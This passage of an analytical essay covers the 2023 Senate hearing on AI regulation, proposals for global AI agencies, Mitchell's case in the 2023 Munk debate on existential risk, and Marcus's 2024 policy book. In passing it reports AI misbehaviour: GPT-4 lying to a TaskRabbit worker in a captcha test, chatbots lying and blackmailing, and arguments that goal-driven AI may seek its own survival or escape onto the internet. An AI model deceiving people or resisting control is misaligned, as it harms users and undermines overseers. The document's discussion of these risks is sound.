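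Altman also asked for a federal agency that could grant and revoke licenses, for independent audits, and for tests of dangerous abilities, such as whether a model can copy itself and escape onto the internet. His plan resembled Marcus's but would have covered different systems. Altman wanted licenses for models above some threshold of computing power or, preferably, of ability. He told Mazie Hirono, a Democrat from Hawaii, that the licensing was meant for models as they approached AGI, not for what they could do at the time. Marcus would have sent ChatGPT itself, the product that had prompted the hearing, for review. Altman could therefore support a licensing agency without conceding that OpenAI should have needed its permission to release ChatGPT.

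Montgomery disagreed with both men. IBM wanted the government to regulate particular uses of AI, with the strictest rules for the riskiest, and to rely on existing regulators. When Lindsey Graham, a Republican from South Carolina, asked whether the country needed a new agency, she answered, "I don't think so". She later agreed with another senator that it was possible to imagine needing one. Hirono objected that the same chatbot can write a joke or help with election fraud, so a regulator would struggle to separate the two uses.

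### Research, inspection and standards

People who call for a global AI agency often have different institutions in mind. Siegele's *A global agency to oversee AI is a tall order* describes CERN as a research organization, the IAEA as a "nuclear cop" and ICAO as mainly a setter of standards.

A laboratory like CERN could study how models acquire this ability, develop a test for it and publish defenses that hospitals could use, but it would have no power to make the company run the test or hand over the model.

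A body like the IAEA could send inspectors to an AI company's data center to check what the company had declared. The IAEA does this with nuclear material, under agreements with governments. But its inspectors cannot enter a country that refuses them, and they cannot shut anything down. North Korea expelled them in 2002 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

An AI equivalent of ICAO would write a standard, for example that no model may go on sale until it has failed to break into a set of test networks. Governments could write the standard into their laws and keep out foreign models that did not meet it, much as they can turn away an aircraft without a valid certificate. The organization could not test the model or punish a government that ignored the standard.

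None of the three organizations could refuse permission, the power Marcus most admired in the FDA. His various proposals make the most sense if national governments hold that power. In the June answers, he listed detailed powers for a national regulator but gave the global agency only the job of coordinating international policy. That role is closest to ICAO's, although Marcus cited CERN before the Senate and Altman preferred the IAEA.

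Chris Coons, a Democrat from Delaware, suggested another model, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research so that governments that disagree about policy can argue from the same facts. Asked which body should bring countries together, Marcus said he was still working out his view. He thought the UN should have a strong voice, and mentioned the work of UNESCO, its cultural and scientific agency, and of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

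### Who would write the rules

Several senators doubted that an agency would stay independent. Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, said that federal agencies usually end up under the control of the industries they are supposed to regulate, and asked why Congress should not let people sue instead. Marcus replied that litigation can take a decade or more and that the law had gaps, such as having no good way to deal with a foreign government producing billions of pieces of misinformation. He did not want to rule lawsuits out, and in his written answers he asked for stronger liability as well as an agency. Hawley had a point, though, that the threat of a suit can change a company's behavior long before a verdict.

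Marcus shared the worry about capture and raised it himself when Peter Welch, a Democrat from Vermont, asked what could go wrong with an agency. He said the rules might be so expensive that only the largest companies could afford to follow them, while the government merely appeared to act. By June this had become his main fear. In *Controlling AI*, which he first posted under the title "Two Models of AI Oversight", Marcus was pleased that Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, had called for both a CERN and an IAEA for AI. But he had felt sick when Vice President Kamala Harris met technology executives in May and the publicity barely mentioned scientists. He argued that if the companies wrote the rules without outside help, the rules would probably be wrong. He wanted independent scientists, ethicists and civil society groups involved, and then "regulation—with teeth".

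Many people asked whether Altman's request for regulation was sincere. Marcus, who had sat three feet from him throughout the hearing, thought it was, at least in part. But he thought it hardly mattered, because Microsoft reportedly had access to all of OpenAI's models, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, was free to race ahead whatever Altman felt.

Inviting independent experts helps only if there are enough of them. Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chairman, warned that without money and scientific expertise, the companies would "run circles around" regulators. When TechCrunch asked Marcus that week where impartial auditors would come from, he named himself and Bengio and estimated that 100,000 computer scientists had some relevant expertise. He admitted that recruiting enough auditors and giving them a reason to do the work was "a real worry".

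His own proposal also gave the companies a large role. Marcus and Reuel had written that no solution would succeed unless both governments and companies supported it. *An international AI regulatory agency would threaten free speech, politicize AI*, a libertarian reply to their article from the Reason Foundation, observed that governments and companies were already the most powerful participants, and asked who would choose the representatives of "society at large". An agency may need the companies' cooperation, as Marcus and Reuel argued, but a company whose consent is necessary can bargain for weaker rules, which is the outcome Marcus feared in June.

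The same critic feared that a president or king could cite the agency's experts on misinformation when punishing speech, because Marcus and Reuel had suggested that the agency might consider how to penalize people who spread falsehoods on a large scale. That fear is reasonable, since a global agency would include governments that already jail people for criticism. The case for an agency would be stronger if it measured misinformation but had no role in penalties.

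### Inspection, China and enforcement

An IAEA inspector can measure uranium, but Reason Foundation's critic asked what an AI inspector would check, when the technology changes quickly and huge numbers of people use it for purposes nobody can list in advance. Altman's remark about chips suggests a partial answer, which is to inspect the few companies that train the largest models rather than the people who use them. But this suits Altman's concerns better than Marcus's, because phishing and propaganda need only ordinary models, including open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Marcus told TechCrunch that Meta had been "a little bit careless" in releasing one such model, LLaMA, and that it was already too late to contain it. At the hearing he asked for inspectors who could examine a company's models and data and run their own tests. That would work for a company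 in a cooperating country, but not for a copy of LLaMA on a criminal's computer.

Graham told Altman that a world organization would never quite get this right without doing something about China. Blumenthal raised a similar objection to a pause, saying that America's adversaries would keep moving. Marcus answered that the United States could keep pace with its rivals in research while still holding back products meant for a hundred million people. This is a good answer for public chatbots, but it does not help with military or hacking systems, which a government can use without releasing them to the public.

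For the rest he relied on shared interests. He told Durbin that no company wants to train some 190 expensive models, one for each country. The next day, in ITPro Today's *AI Leader Sees a Rare Chance in Congress for Wins on Regulation* (2023), he said that different countries' wishes overlapped a good deal. That may explain why companies would accept common standards, but a government needs a stronger reason to admit foreign inspectors. The IAEA offers one, since countries that accept its safeguards can get help with civilian nuclear power. Cosmos' *Redlining the robots* describes a similar bargain for AI, in which the United States and China would share some of their technology with other countries. Nabil, in *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, doubts that any single agency could manage, because AI raises different problems in different fields and the UN's members are increasingly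 divided.

Marcus said the least about enforcement. When Durbin asked how an international body could get authority over everyone involved, Marcus replied that the question was probably "over my pay grade". He said that governments and UNESCO already agreed on principles such as transparency, and that the hard part was getting anyone to follow them. He returned to the problem in *Taming Silicon Valley*, his 2024 book on AI policy.

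### What existed by late 2026

Three years later, the UN had created two bodies closer to Coons's suggestion than to Marcus's, neither of which is an inspectorate or a licensing authority. Secretary-General António Guterres explained in Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) that the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is meant to give all countries the same evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance is meant to give every country a voice. The Dialogue held its first session in Geneva in July 2026, where the panel was due to present a preliminary report.

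That same month Altman proposed a forum led by the United States. Simon Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, and Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at Southampton, noted in *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (2026) that his article did not mention the UN. Both had served on the UN's advisory body on AI. They wanted an international agency that would maintain shared evidence, support common standards for testing and incident reports, and help poorer governments learn to regulate, but would not license every model. They argued that willing countries could start without the United States or China, because all governments face the same difficulty of controlling technology in private hands. Such a coalition could write standards, but it would have much less influence over companies in the two countries it had left out.

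The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026 shows what a willing group would accept. Six countries signed it, including France and Canada, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The text, in the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), states that no state, company or international organization can manage the risks alone. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that the signatories promised shutdown mechanisms, shared alerts about serious incidents, and outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines and no common limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that the document lacked teeth. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

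Marcus had asked for outside review before any wide release, but "where appropriate" lets a company decide that review is unnecessary. The promise to share alerts, however, would meet one of his and Reuel's aims, getting expert advice quickly when something new goes wrong. Altman's company had also now agreed to an international commitment, though a much weaker one than the IAEA model he had cited to the Senate.

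Two weeks later, at a summit in Barbados, Guterres went further and asked governments for a framework to manage AI risks within a year, with independent and credible oversight and more openness about serious incidents and near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reported that countries could begin by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight. Participants also proposed regional pools of computing power for countries that lack it, which could become part of a bargain like the IAEA's.

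The next day Guterres told the Security Council that people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because governments held their makers to account. Marcus had drawn on the same three industries in 2023. The latest agreement between the US government and the companies, however, relied mainly on self-regulation. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reported that President Donald Trump had brought together top executives in September, and that they had signed the document. The UN can agree on a testing standard without American support, but it would need Washington's consent to send inspectors to OpenAI.

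## Melanie Mitchell's case against existential risk in the 2023 Munk Debate

While Marcus was asking governments to restrain AI, Mitchell was telling audiences that it did not threaten humanity's existence. On 22 June 2023, she spoke at a Munk Debate in Toronto on the motion "AI research and development poses an existential threat" (Munk Debates, *Artificial Intelligence Debate*, 2023). Bengio and Tegmark argued for the motion, and Mitchell and LeCun argued against it. Bengio had signed the extinction statement three weeks earlier, and Tegmark had organized the pause letter.

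The moderator, Rudyard Griffiths, used existential risk in Bostrom's strict sense, which would probably exclude a disaster that killed one person in a hundred. The motion named no date, so the speakers could argue about different periods without noticing. Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Munk AI debate: confusions and possible cruxes*, complained that all four speakers kept drifting into how soon dangerous AI might come and whether LLMs would lead to it. He pointed out, with an example much like Russell's asteroid, that a threat can be existential even if it is a century away. Byrnes, who works on AI safety, sided with Bengio and Tegmark but found fault with both teams.

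Mitchell and LeCun also disagreed with each other. LeCun argued mostly that strong AI would be safe. He thought human-level AI might arrive within 5 to 20 years, through his own design rather than LLMs, and that engineers would make it safe as they had turbojets. In an interview for The Hub recorded before the debate, he told Griffiths that chatbots like ChatGPT would be "intrinsically unsafe" if scaling could bring them to human level, which he doubted. Mitchell argued mostly that strong AI was a long way off, and she expected neither LLMs nor LeCun's design to produce dangerous AI in the foreseeable future.

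### The fallacy of dumb superintelligence

Mitchell did have one argument that strong AI would be safe. People who fear AI often imagine a machine that takes a well-meant request too literally, like Russell's climate system. According to Video Highlight's *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the recording, Mitchell called this the fallacy of dumb superintelligence. She argued that a machine smarter than people in every respect would know that someone who asks it to fix the climate wants humanity to survive. Intelligence, she said, includes insight into one's own goals and the likely effects of one's actions. It would make no sense to give a machine without that insight unchecked autonomy and resources.

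Mitchell had made much the same argument against Russell in 2021, in a podcast debate on whether the quest for "true AI" was one of the great existential risks of the time. The forum post *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates* reports her saying that a machine that could not work out what people meant by incomplete instructions did not deserve to be called truly intelligent. In December 2022, Mind Matters' *Santa Fe Prof Dissects End-of-World Super-AI Claims* reported her criticism of Bostrom's best-known example, in which a superintelligent AI told to make paper clips keeps making them at humanity's expense.

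On stage, her opponents answered that intelligence is a tool that serves good and bad purposes equally well, and that a more intelligent Hitler would have been worse. Byrnes later made the point more precisely by dividing common sense into knowledge of facts, such as that mice are smaller than elephants, and knowledge of what one ought to do, such as not murdering a friend to take his belongings. A clever sociopath knows what other people consider wrong but does not care, and a machine might be the same.

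This reply succeeds, and it also applies to Pinker's argument. Mitchell's emphasis on understanding does not answer it, because a machine would need to understand people to deceive them. Her 2021 version avoids the objection only by defining true intelligence to exclude machines that ignore human wishes, and a machine could be dangerous without being truly intelligent in that sense.

But the reply shows only that such a machine is possible. One reader who commented on Karl von Wendt's *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (2023) accepted that a very intelligent AI could have almost any goal, but noted that this doesn't establish how likely a bad goal is. Engineers might find it fairly easy to give AI systems decent goals. Byrnes thinks they won't find it easy, for technical reasons that nobody had time to explain at the Toronto debate. Mitchell was also right that the stories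 about misread requests are poor illustrations, because a machine that could not tell what "fix the climate" means would probably make other mistakes that gave people a chance to stop it.

Mitchell's remark about autonomy is less reassuring, because in her 2019 book she had worried that people would hand power to machines that lack basic understanding, even though doing so may make no sense.

### Machines without wants

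Mitchell told Griffiths that current systems have "no agency of their own". She said that they have no desires, and that people project intelligence and goals onto them because the systems use human language. Her example was the captcha test that Marcus had cited that spring. The *New York Times* had reported that GPT-4 hired a human worker on its own and then lied. Mitchell looked into the story for her newsletter and found that GPT-4 could not hire anyone or even use the web. A person had typed in the prompts, suggested using a worker from the website TaskRabbit, and carried out the steps.

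GPT-4 still produced the lie, but it showed much less initiative in the test than the newspaper's account implied. This correction weakens Marcus's use of the example, though not his worry about people connecting such models to other software.

During the debate, someone pointed out that a programmer can put a chatbot inside another program that gives it a goal. Auto-GPT already did this, and companies have since turned such systems, called agents, into ordinary products. Bengio told Griffiths that a goal might be enough to make a system dangerous, because survival is a useful step toward almost any goal and may require controlling people. Russell made the same point about survival in answer to Pinker. Mitchell's claim was true of the chatbots of 2023 as released, but it offers little reassurance about systems that people deliberately set to work on long tasks.

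### What counts as evidence

Mitchell's main objection was that the case for the motion was speculative. She said that people in the 1950s and 1960s had wrongly predicted dangerous superintelligent machines. She argued that human intelligence is adapted to human bodies, needs and societies, while AI systems learn from data that people have produced and lack a basic understanding of the world. She compared halting AI research over unfounded fears to halting vaccines for the same reason, and said the world would lose benefits in science, medicine and education.

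Bengio replied that there is no evidence for the teapot floating between the planets in an old philosophical example, but there is plenty of evidence that AI systems have been getting more intelligent. He told Griffiths that he had changed his mind because the latest advances had come from more computing power and data, without any new scientific idea. He said he would worry even if superhuman AI were 20 years away, because governments had done so little about climate change over several decades. Tegmark said in his own interview that only three years earlier, most AI researchers had thought machines would take decades to master language. Failed predictions are a reason for humility, but some of them were predictions that progress would be slow.

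Byrnes agreed with Mitchell that LLMs were a dead end, but not that dangerous AI must therefore be more than 30 years away. Human-level intelligence may require a better grasp of cause and effect, built-in knowledge of physics, or a body and a social life, but he pointed out that other researchers are working on each of these. He thought nobody should be 99 percent confident about what an entire field will fail to do in 30 years, which is a normal planning period for infrastructure or a pension.

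He also objected to the kind of proof Mitchell seemed to want. If astronomers saw a fleet of alien spaceships approaching Earth, he argued, nobody could produce a tested mathematical model of the danger, yet it would be absurd to call the danger negligible. The comparison assumes that something is on its way, which Mitchell denied. But it shows that the lack of a model is not evidence of safety, and her own forecast had no tested model behind it either. On this point, Bengio, Tegmark and Byrnes have the stronger argument.

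Mitchell's case was stronger on the probability estimates people were citing. Tegmark asked his opponents how likely machines were to take over most human tasks within 20 years, but nobody had a good way to calculate this. Von Wendt, who admitted to being heavily biased toward Tegmark's side, at first listed Bengio's estimate of the existential risk as 10 to 50 percent. Bengio wrote in to correct him, explaining that the figure was the chance of superhuman AI arriving and that he had obtained it by asking researchers at a workshop to raise their hands.

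That spring Mitchell had fact-checked a more influential statistic, that half of AI researchers saw a 10 percent chance of AI killing everyone. It came from a 2022 survey sent to 4,271 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Only 738 of them, about 17 percent, answered any of it. Of those who answered the relevant question, 48 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance to an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction. Sundin complained in *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk* that Tegmark and other public figures were repeating the claim, and recommended Mitchell's post on it.

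"Half of AI researchers" was therefore an overstatement, because most of them had not replied. But the low response rate does not show that those who did not reply were less worried. A follow-up survey in 2023 got similar answers. Between 38 and 51 percent of respondents, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. Many specialists clearly took the danger seriously, but their answers are opinions about the future, not the scientific evidence Mitchell was asking for.

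### Terrorists and competitors

Griffiths asked Mitchell which of her opponents' arguments she found most credible, and she answered, "I think the bad actor scenario is the only plausible one". She doubted even that scenario, saying on stage that AI would add little because a terrorist group could already find instructions for terrible weapons online. She also drew on her own field, the study of complex systems, which can be fragile but also resilient. She argued that institutions and technologies form layers that protect society from a sudden shock, and that a plot to kill everyone would have to get through all of them.

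Bengio thought that once many people had access to a machine smarter than humans, someone would almost certainly use it maliciously or give it disastrous instructions by mistake. Tegmark pointed to mass shooters in the United States, who try to kill as many people as they can. LeCun answered that people with good intentions are more numerous and better funded, so they would have more powerful AI. He said social networks already relied on AI to remove terrorist propaganda and hate speech. But taking down a post an hour late usually does limited harm, unlike a delay in defending against an engineered disease.

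Mitchell's argument is strong against the AI of 2023. Would-be mass murderers needed materials, skill and luck, so a chatbot that repeated information already online did not remove their main obstacles. Her argument is weaker against the machine Bengio described, which would supply much of the skill and could keep adjusting its plans as defenses appeared. Society has survived wars, epidemics and crashes, but it has never faced an opponent like that. The motion's high bar also helped her, because she only had to show that AI would not end or permanently ruin civilization, not that it could not help someone kill a million people.

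Tegmark also described a danger that requires no harmful intent. Companies that replace workers and then managers with superhuman AI would outcompete those that do not, and armies and governments would face the same pressure. People would gradually give up control until they were neither needed nor in charge. Mitchell told Griffiths that she saw no evidence for this, because humans are such a large part of how AI works. On stage, the motion's opponents said that people had adapted to writing and calculators without losing control of their own lives.

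Her opponents replied that earlier machines replaced people's muscles but not their brains, whereas superhuman AI would replace both. That reply seems right if such AI arrives, in which case calculators are a poor guide, but Mitchell is right if it does not. The question of competition therefore depends on her forecast, about which the two sides had already disagreed.

### Distraction and marketing

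In her opening and closing statements, Mitchell said that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI is already doing or will soon do, such as spreading disinformation, reinforcing bias and eliminating jobs. She criticized Hinton for playing down misinformation and bias compared with the danger of AI taking over. She had also told Griffiths that it is "great marketing" for a company to say its product is powerful enough to destroy humanity.

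Byrnes disliked the distraction argument most of all. By the same logic, he wrote, climate change distracts from obesity, and obesity distracts from something else. Some present and future problems also share a cause, since engineers cannot easily inspect the inner workings of large models, whether the models recommend videos or run a power grid. The argument also assumes what it is supposed to prove. If AI has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone, it deserves attention even if other causes get less. If the chance is one in "a gazillion", as Byrnes put it, the risk can be ignored without the distraction argument.

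The claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms therefore fails as an argument against the motion, though it might still be true of politics. Newspapers have limited space and legislators limited time, and a government that spends its effort on distant dangers may neglect biased hiring software. But that would need evidence, and Mitchell's examples were of people dismissing present harms, not of governments dropping work on them. The talk of extinction had coincided with the Senate hearing at which Marcus described present harms at length.

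The charge of marketing returned in September 2026, when the Anthropic safety researcher Evan Hubinger put the odds of human extinction within the next decade above 10 percent. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that many people saw his post either as a blunder or as deliberate "fear marketing" weeks before the company was due to go public. But Hubinger also said that Anthropic had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control, which seems unlikely to attract investors. Axios also noted that Hinton had put the chance of extinction at 10 to 20 percent. Hinton had left Google and Bengio was a university professor, so a wish to promote a product does not easily explain their views, and even a commercial motive would not show whether a warning is true.

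### A three-point swing

Before the speeches, 67 percent of the audience supported the motion and 33 percent opposed it. Griffiths was more impressed that 92 percent said they might change their minds. The voting system failed at the end, so Griffiths tried a show of hands, declared a provisional draw, and promised to email ticket buyers a ballot. The final tally was 64 percent for the motion and 36 percent against. Munk Debates recorded a 3-point swing and a win for Mitchell and LeCun, since the series gives victory to the side that gains votes. Global Nerdy reported a 4-point gain, possibly because of rounding.

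Von Wendt, who had expected Bengio and Tegmark to win easily, wondered whether Mitchell's outright dismissal of the danger had made LeCun look like a moderate, but the shift in the vote is too small to need such an explanation. Nobody reported how many people returned the emailed ballot, and those who did may have differed from those who voted in the hall. If nobody had changed their mind, but 57 percent of the motion's opponents and only 50 percent of its supporters had returned a ballot, the result would still have been 64 to 36.

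Munk Debates (2023) made the opposite mistake when it stated in a notice that only 3 percent of the audience had changed their opinions. A net swing of 3 points could also result from many people switching in both directions. In the vote after hearing Mitchell's case, nearly two-thirds of those who answered still considered AI an existential threat, though this was an audience that had chosen to spend an evening on the subject.

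### Regulation and risk after the debate

Mitchell opposed the motion, but she did not oppose regulating AI. In June 2023 she told Griffiths that she was "very optimistic" about governments' efforts to regulate it, and she agreed with him that earlier rules had kept genetic engineering from becoming the threat many people feared. When he said that the companies themselves were asking for regulation, she replied that they sometimes lobbied against it too. Unlike Marcus, she offered no plan for a new agency, and unlike Tegmark, she thought fear of superintelligence was a bad reason for rules.

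She took up that last point again in September 2025, after the *New York Times* columnist Thomas Friedman warned of an approaching superintelligence and called for the United States and China to regulate AI together. The Decoder's *Melanie Mitchell accuses NYT columnist Thomas Friedman of "magical thinking" about AI* reported her reply that Friedman's claims lacked scientific evidence. His examples included chatbots with hidden agendas and an AI that had supposedly taught itself new languages. Mitchell said that training data could explain such cases and that others had already debunked them. Her reply weakens Friedman's reasons for cooperation, but the two countries could still have good reason to work together against fraud or computer break-ins.

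In July 2025 Mitchell used her newsletter, *AI: A Guide for Thinking Humans*, to introduce her column for the journal *Science* on why chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude were "misbehaving in all kinds of ways", including lying and blackmail. She had disputed how much the machine had done in the captcha case, but now she accepted that machines were misbehaving and tried to explain why. That year she and Bengio also helped write a paper on building "wise machines", which is listed on her website. The paper concerns metacognition, the ability to monitor and regulate one's own thinking. This is close to the insight into one's goals that she had described in Toronto as part of intelligence, and a research program to build it into machines suggests that they will not simply acquire it as they become more capable.

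In *Looking at AGI through the lens of natural intelligence* (2026), a Santa Fe Institute article, she criticized how AI companies think about intelligence, saying that cognitive scientists understand it as "much broader than just solving tasks". The article contrasted this view with the companies' habit of dividing intelligence into small tasks, which leaves out most of what people do, including learning from one another and acting in the physical world.

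Mitchell (2026) explained in *On AI and "Jagged Intelligence"* that *The Yale Review* chose the alarming subtitle of her essay that June, "The dangerous unknowns at the heart of LLMs". She had wanted to call the essay "The Nature of AI's Intelligence". "Jagged" describes how AI systems do very well on some problems and fail surprisingly on others that look similar. A person who is good at one task is usually good at similar tasks, but Mitchell (2026) argued in *Jagged Intelligence* that this does not hold for AI. She quoted OpenAI cofounder Ilya Sutskever as saying that these models generalize "dramatically worse than people".

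Jaggedness supports her doubts about whether AI is close to human intelligence, but it also undermines her argument about dumb superintelligence, which assumed a machine smarter than people in all respects. A machine with uneven abilities could be far better than any human at planning or breaking into computers but poor at judging what people want. Mitchell could answer that such a machine would not be superintelligent, and that its weaknesses would give people a way to stop it. Whether they would depends on which weaknesses it has, and she describes them as hard to predict.

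## Taming Silicon Valley, Marcus's 2024 book on AI policy

Unlike Mitchell, who welcomed regulation but left the details to others, Marcus wrote a book of proposals. MIT Press published *Taming Silicon Valley* on 17 September 2024, sixteen months after his Senate testimony. In the introduction, he recalls buying the original iPod on the day it came out and says he now dreads new technology. He dates the change to the rush of chatbots that followed ChatGPT.

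Marcus names four problems: generative AI is unreliable, its makers behave less responsibly than they talk, they exaggerate what it can do, and a few of them are gaining too much power. He still hopes that AI will transform science and medicine, and he does not want people to stop building it.

### Twelve threats

The first part of the book lists twelve immediate threats, according to a reader's review on Goodreads. People can deliberately use generative AI for disinformation, market manipulation, nonconsensual deepfakes, other crime, and cyberattacks or bioweapons. The systems can also spread misinformation, defame people, discriminate, leak private data, and mislead users who rely on them too much, all without anyone intending it. Building them uses other people's intellectual property without consent and damages the environment. Extinction is not on the list, although Marcus mentions accidental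 war and "fleets of robots run amok" as worst cases in the introduction.

Marcus's evidence on elections includes a fake recording in which a leading Slovak candidate seemed to discuss rigging the 2023 vote, and robocalls that used a clone of Joe Biden's voice to urge New Hampshire voters to stay home. Marcus also describes how a friend used ChatGPT to write a story in a few minutes about Congress conspiring with space aliens, with invented officials and documents.

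The attorney Michael M. Rosen, in *AI in the Crosshairs*, a critical review of the book for the Washington Free Beacon, objected that Marcus gives little evidence that such fakes do more harm than the distortions people have always produced. Rosen is right about elections. Marcus writes only that the Slovak result "may have turned" on the recording, and the alien story shows that propaganda is easy to make, not that anyone believes it. The objection is weaker for deepfake pornography and fake kidnappings with cloned voices, because these have identifiable victims.

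### How companies shape opinion and policy

The second part explains why governments had done so little. In a chapter that Fortune published as *How Elon Musk, Sam Altman, and the Silicon Valley elite manipulate the public*, Marcus describes several habits, including hype. For example, in December 2023 Google released a video in which its Gemini model seemed to comment live on a person's drawings. Google had assembled the video from still images and added the voice later, but its share price briefly rose 5 percent.

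Another habit is playing down harm. LeCun argued in late 2022 that LLMs had been available for four years and nobody could point to a victim. The following May, Microsoft's chief economist, Michael Schwarz, said governments should wait to regulate until there was at least a thousand dollars' worth of damage. Marcus compares such arguments to the tobacco companies' denials about cancer. The comparison is unfair to LeCun, because the tobacco companies denied existing evidence, while he disputed a prediction. But Marcus was right that a lack of victims so far proved little about the future.

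Like Mitchell, Marcus regards companies' talk of extinction as marketing and a distraction from problems they cannot solve. He notes that many executives signed the extinction statement, but none seemed to slow down. In an interview (Hendrix, 2024, *Gary Marcus Wants to Tame Silicon Valley*), he called Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, perhaps the worst offender. But in 2023 he had explained such behavior more charitably, saying that Microsoft could race ahead regardless of how Altman felt.

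Marcus's account of lobbying is easier to confirm. Sue Halpern's essay *The Coming Tech Autocracy* (2024), in The New York Review of Books, reports that technology companies spent more than 100 million euros in one year trying, unsuccessfully, to make the European Union's AI rules voluntary. Halpern also reports that an organization backed by Silicon Valley billionaires was paying the salaries of AI fellows in U.S. congressional offices.

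Marcus's charge of hype has held up least well. Models have become far more capable since 2024, and driverless taxis, which he then described as prototypes, now carry paying passengers in several American cities. His complaints about secrecy and lobbying do not depend on how capable the technology is.

### The eleven demands

The third part sets out eleven demands, one to a chapter:

1. **Data rights:** consent and payment for people whose work or data trains a model.
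2. **Privacy:** limits on what companies collect about people and how they use it.
3. **Transparency:** disclosure of training data, algorithms, sources, corporate conduct, and environmental and labor costs.
4. **Liability:** legal responsibility for the harm a product does.
5. **AI literacy:** public education about what AI can and cannot do.
6. **Independent oversight:** scrutiny by people the companies do not control.
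7. **Layered oversight:** several kinds of check, so that safety does not rest on one of them.
8. **Incentives:** tax rules that favor AI that benefits society.
9. **An AI agency:** a national regulator with technical staff.
10. **International governance:** cooperation between countries, including a binding treaty.
11. **Research into trustworthy AI:** public money for alternatives to today's LLMs.

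Marcus told Hendrix that he had tried to keep the list as short as possible. He thought creating an agency was the best single thing Congress could do, because technology changes faster than legislators can write laws. He said nobody expects senators to study the trial data for Wegovy, a weight-loss drug, before patients can take it. The book also suggests that the government consider a universal basic income for people who lose their jobs to AI. Publishers Weekly praised this idea in a review quoted by Penguin Random House.

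### Liability: the professor and the chatbot

The book returns to the law professor whom a chatbot falsely accused of sexual harassment. If he sued the company that made the chatbot, the company might first invoke Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 American law that protects websites from liability for what other people post on them. Someone libeled on Facebook, for example, can sue the person who wrote the post but not Facebook.

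A chatbot, however, composes its own sentences. Reason, a libertarian magazine, argues that this makes the chatbot the speaker. Marketplace's *Section 230 co-author says the law doesn’t protect AI chatbots* (2023) reported that Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230 as a congressman, also thinks it does not cover them. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech* (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, 2024) suggests that the answer may still depend on how a system works. A chatbot that copies a sentence from a web page is more likely to be protected than one that invents a newspaper article.

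If Section 230 does not apply, the professor still has to win a defamation case. Marcus told Hendrix that existing law might not cover a machine, because courts usually ask about intent and machines have none. This overstates the problem, since a private person can often win by showing that a publisher was careless, and a company can be careless. But carelessness is hard to prove. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a radio host sued after ChatGPT told a journalist that the host had been accused of embezzlement. In May 2025 a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI, partly because the company warned users about errors and the journalist had not believed the answer.

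Marcus wanted Congress to end Section 230, impose cash penalties and pass stricter product liability laws. Under strict product liability, an injured person has to show that a product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that anyone was careless. If this rule extended to defamation, the professor would not have to prove carelessness, the hardest part of his case. Cash penalties would help when a false statement hurts thousands of people too slightly for any of them to find it worthwhile to sue.

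Deciding what counts as a defect is difficult. Every LLM sometimes invents things, so if one false sentence were enough, a company could hardly offer a chatbot. If only an unusually high rate of errors counted, the professor would need test results that the company holds, so his case would depend on the transparency Marcus demands. A company could also respond to liability by blocking the professor's name, which would protect him but not the next victim. Robert Post, a law professor at Yale quoted by The Daily Upside (2025), wants technically informed national standards instead of different answers from different juries.

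### Data rights: the novelist and the model

Marcus demands that companies get novelists' consent and pay them when using their books to train models. This demand also depends on transparency, because novelists first have to find out that a company used their books.

Brookings' *The case for consent in the AI data gold rush* (2025) favors an opt-in rule, under which an AI company would need permission before training on a book. *Consent and Compensation*, in the Virginia Law Review, proposes an opt-out. Copyright owners who had documented an infringement could make the company remove their work from its databases. A levy on AI companies would pay those who did not object. The opt-in rule protects even a novelist who has never heard of the model. The levy is easier for companies because they would not have to find and negotiate with millions of authors.

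Dividing the money fairly would be harder. A music service can count how often people play a song, but Marcus explained to Hendrix that a generative model breaks its training material into tiny pieces and cannot trace the parts of an answer to their sources. He and the artist Reid Southen had asked image generators for an Italian plumber and received Nintendo's Mario. Anyone can recognize Mario, but a user would probably not notice that an image drew on a little-known photographer's work. The simplest solution would be to pay for each work in the training data, regardless of how much the model drew on it.

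OpenAI told Britain's House of Lords that it would be impossible to train leading models without copyrighted material. Marcus answered that the company could buy licenses, and called its request for free use "the greatest intellectual property land grab in history". Licenses do not necessarily help authors, though. *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (Jia, Oala and colleagues, 2026) examined 73 public data deals and found that most of the value went to aggregators, while creators' documented royalties rounded to zero.

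That finding supports Jewell's complaint in *Book Commentary*, a review for the Arts Fuse, that Marcus's rules would in practice serve those who already hold power. A data right would need to specify the creator's share, or publishers and platforms could keep nearly all the money. Jewell also doubted that appeals about stolen work would move a public used to pirating software and music.

American courts have given authors some money but not the right Marcus wanted. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a federal judge ruled in June 2025 that training on lawfully bought books was fair use, but that keeping a library of pirated books was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly half a million books. Under that ruling, a company could buy one copy of the novel, scan it and train on it without asking the novelist. Other judges may disagree, and whether training on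 copyrighted books is fair use was still unsettled in late 2026.

### From better engineering to a boycott

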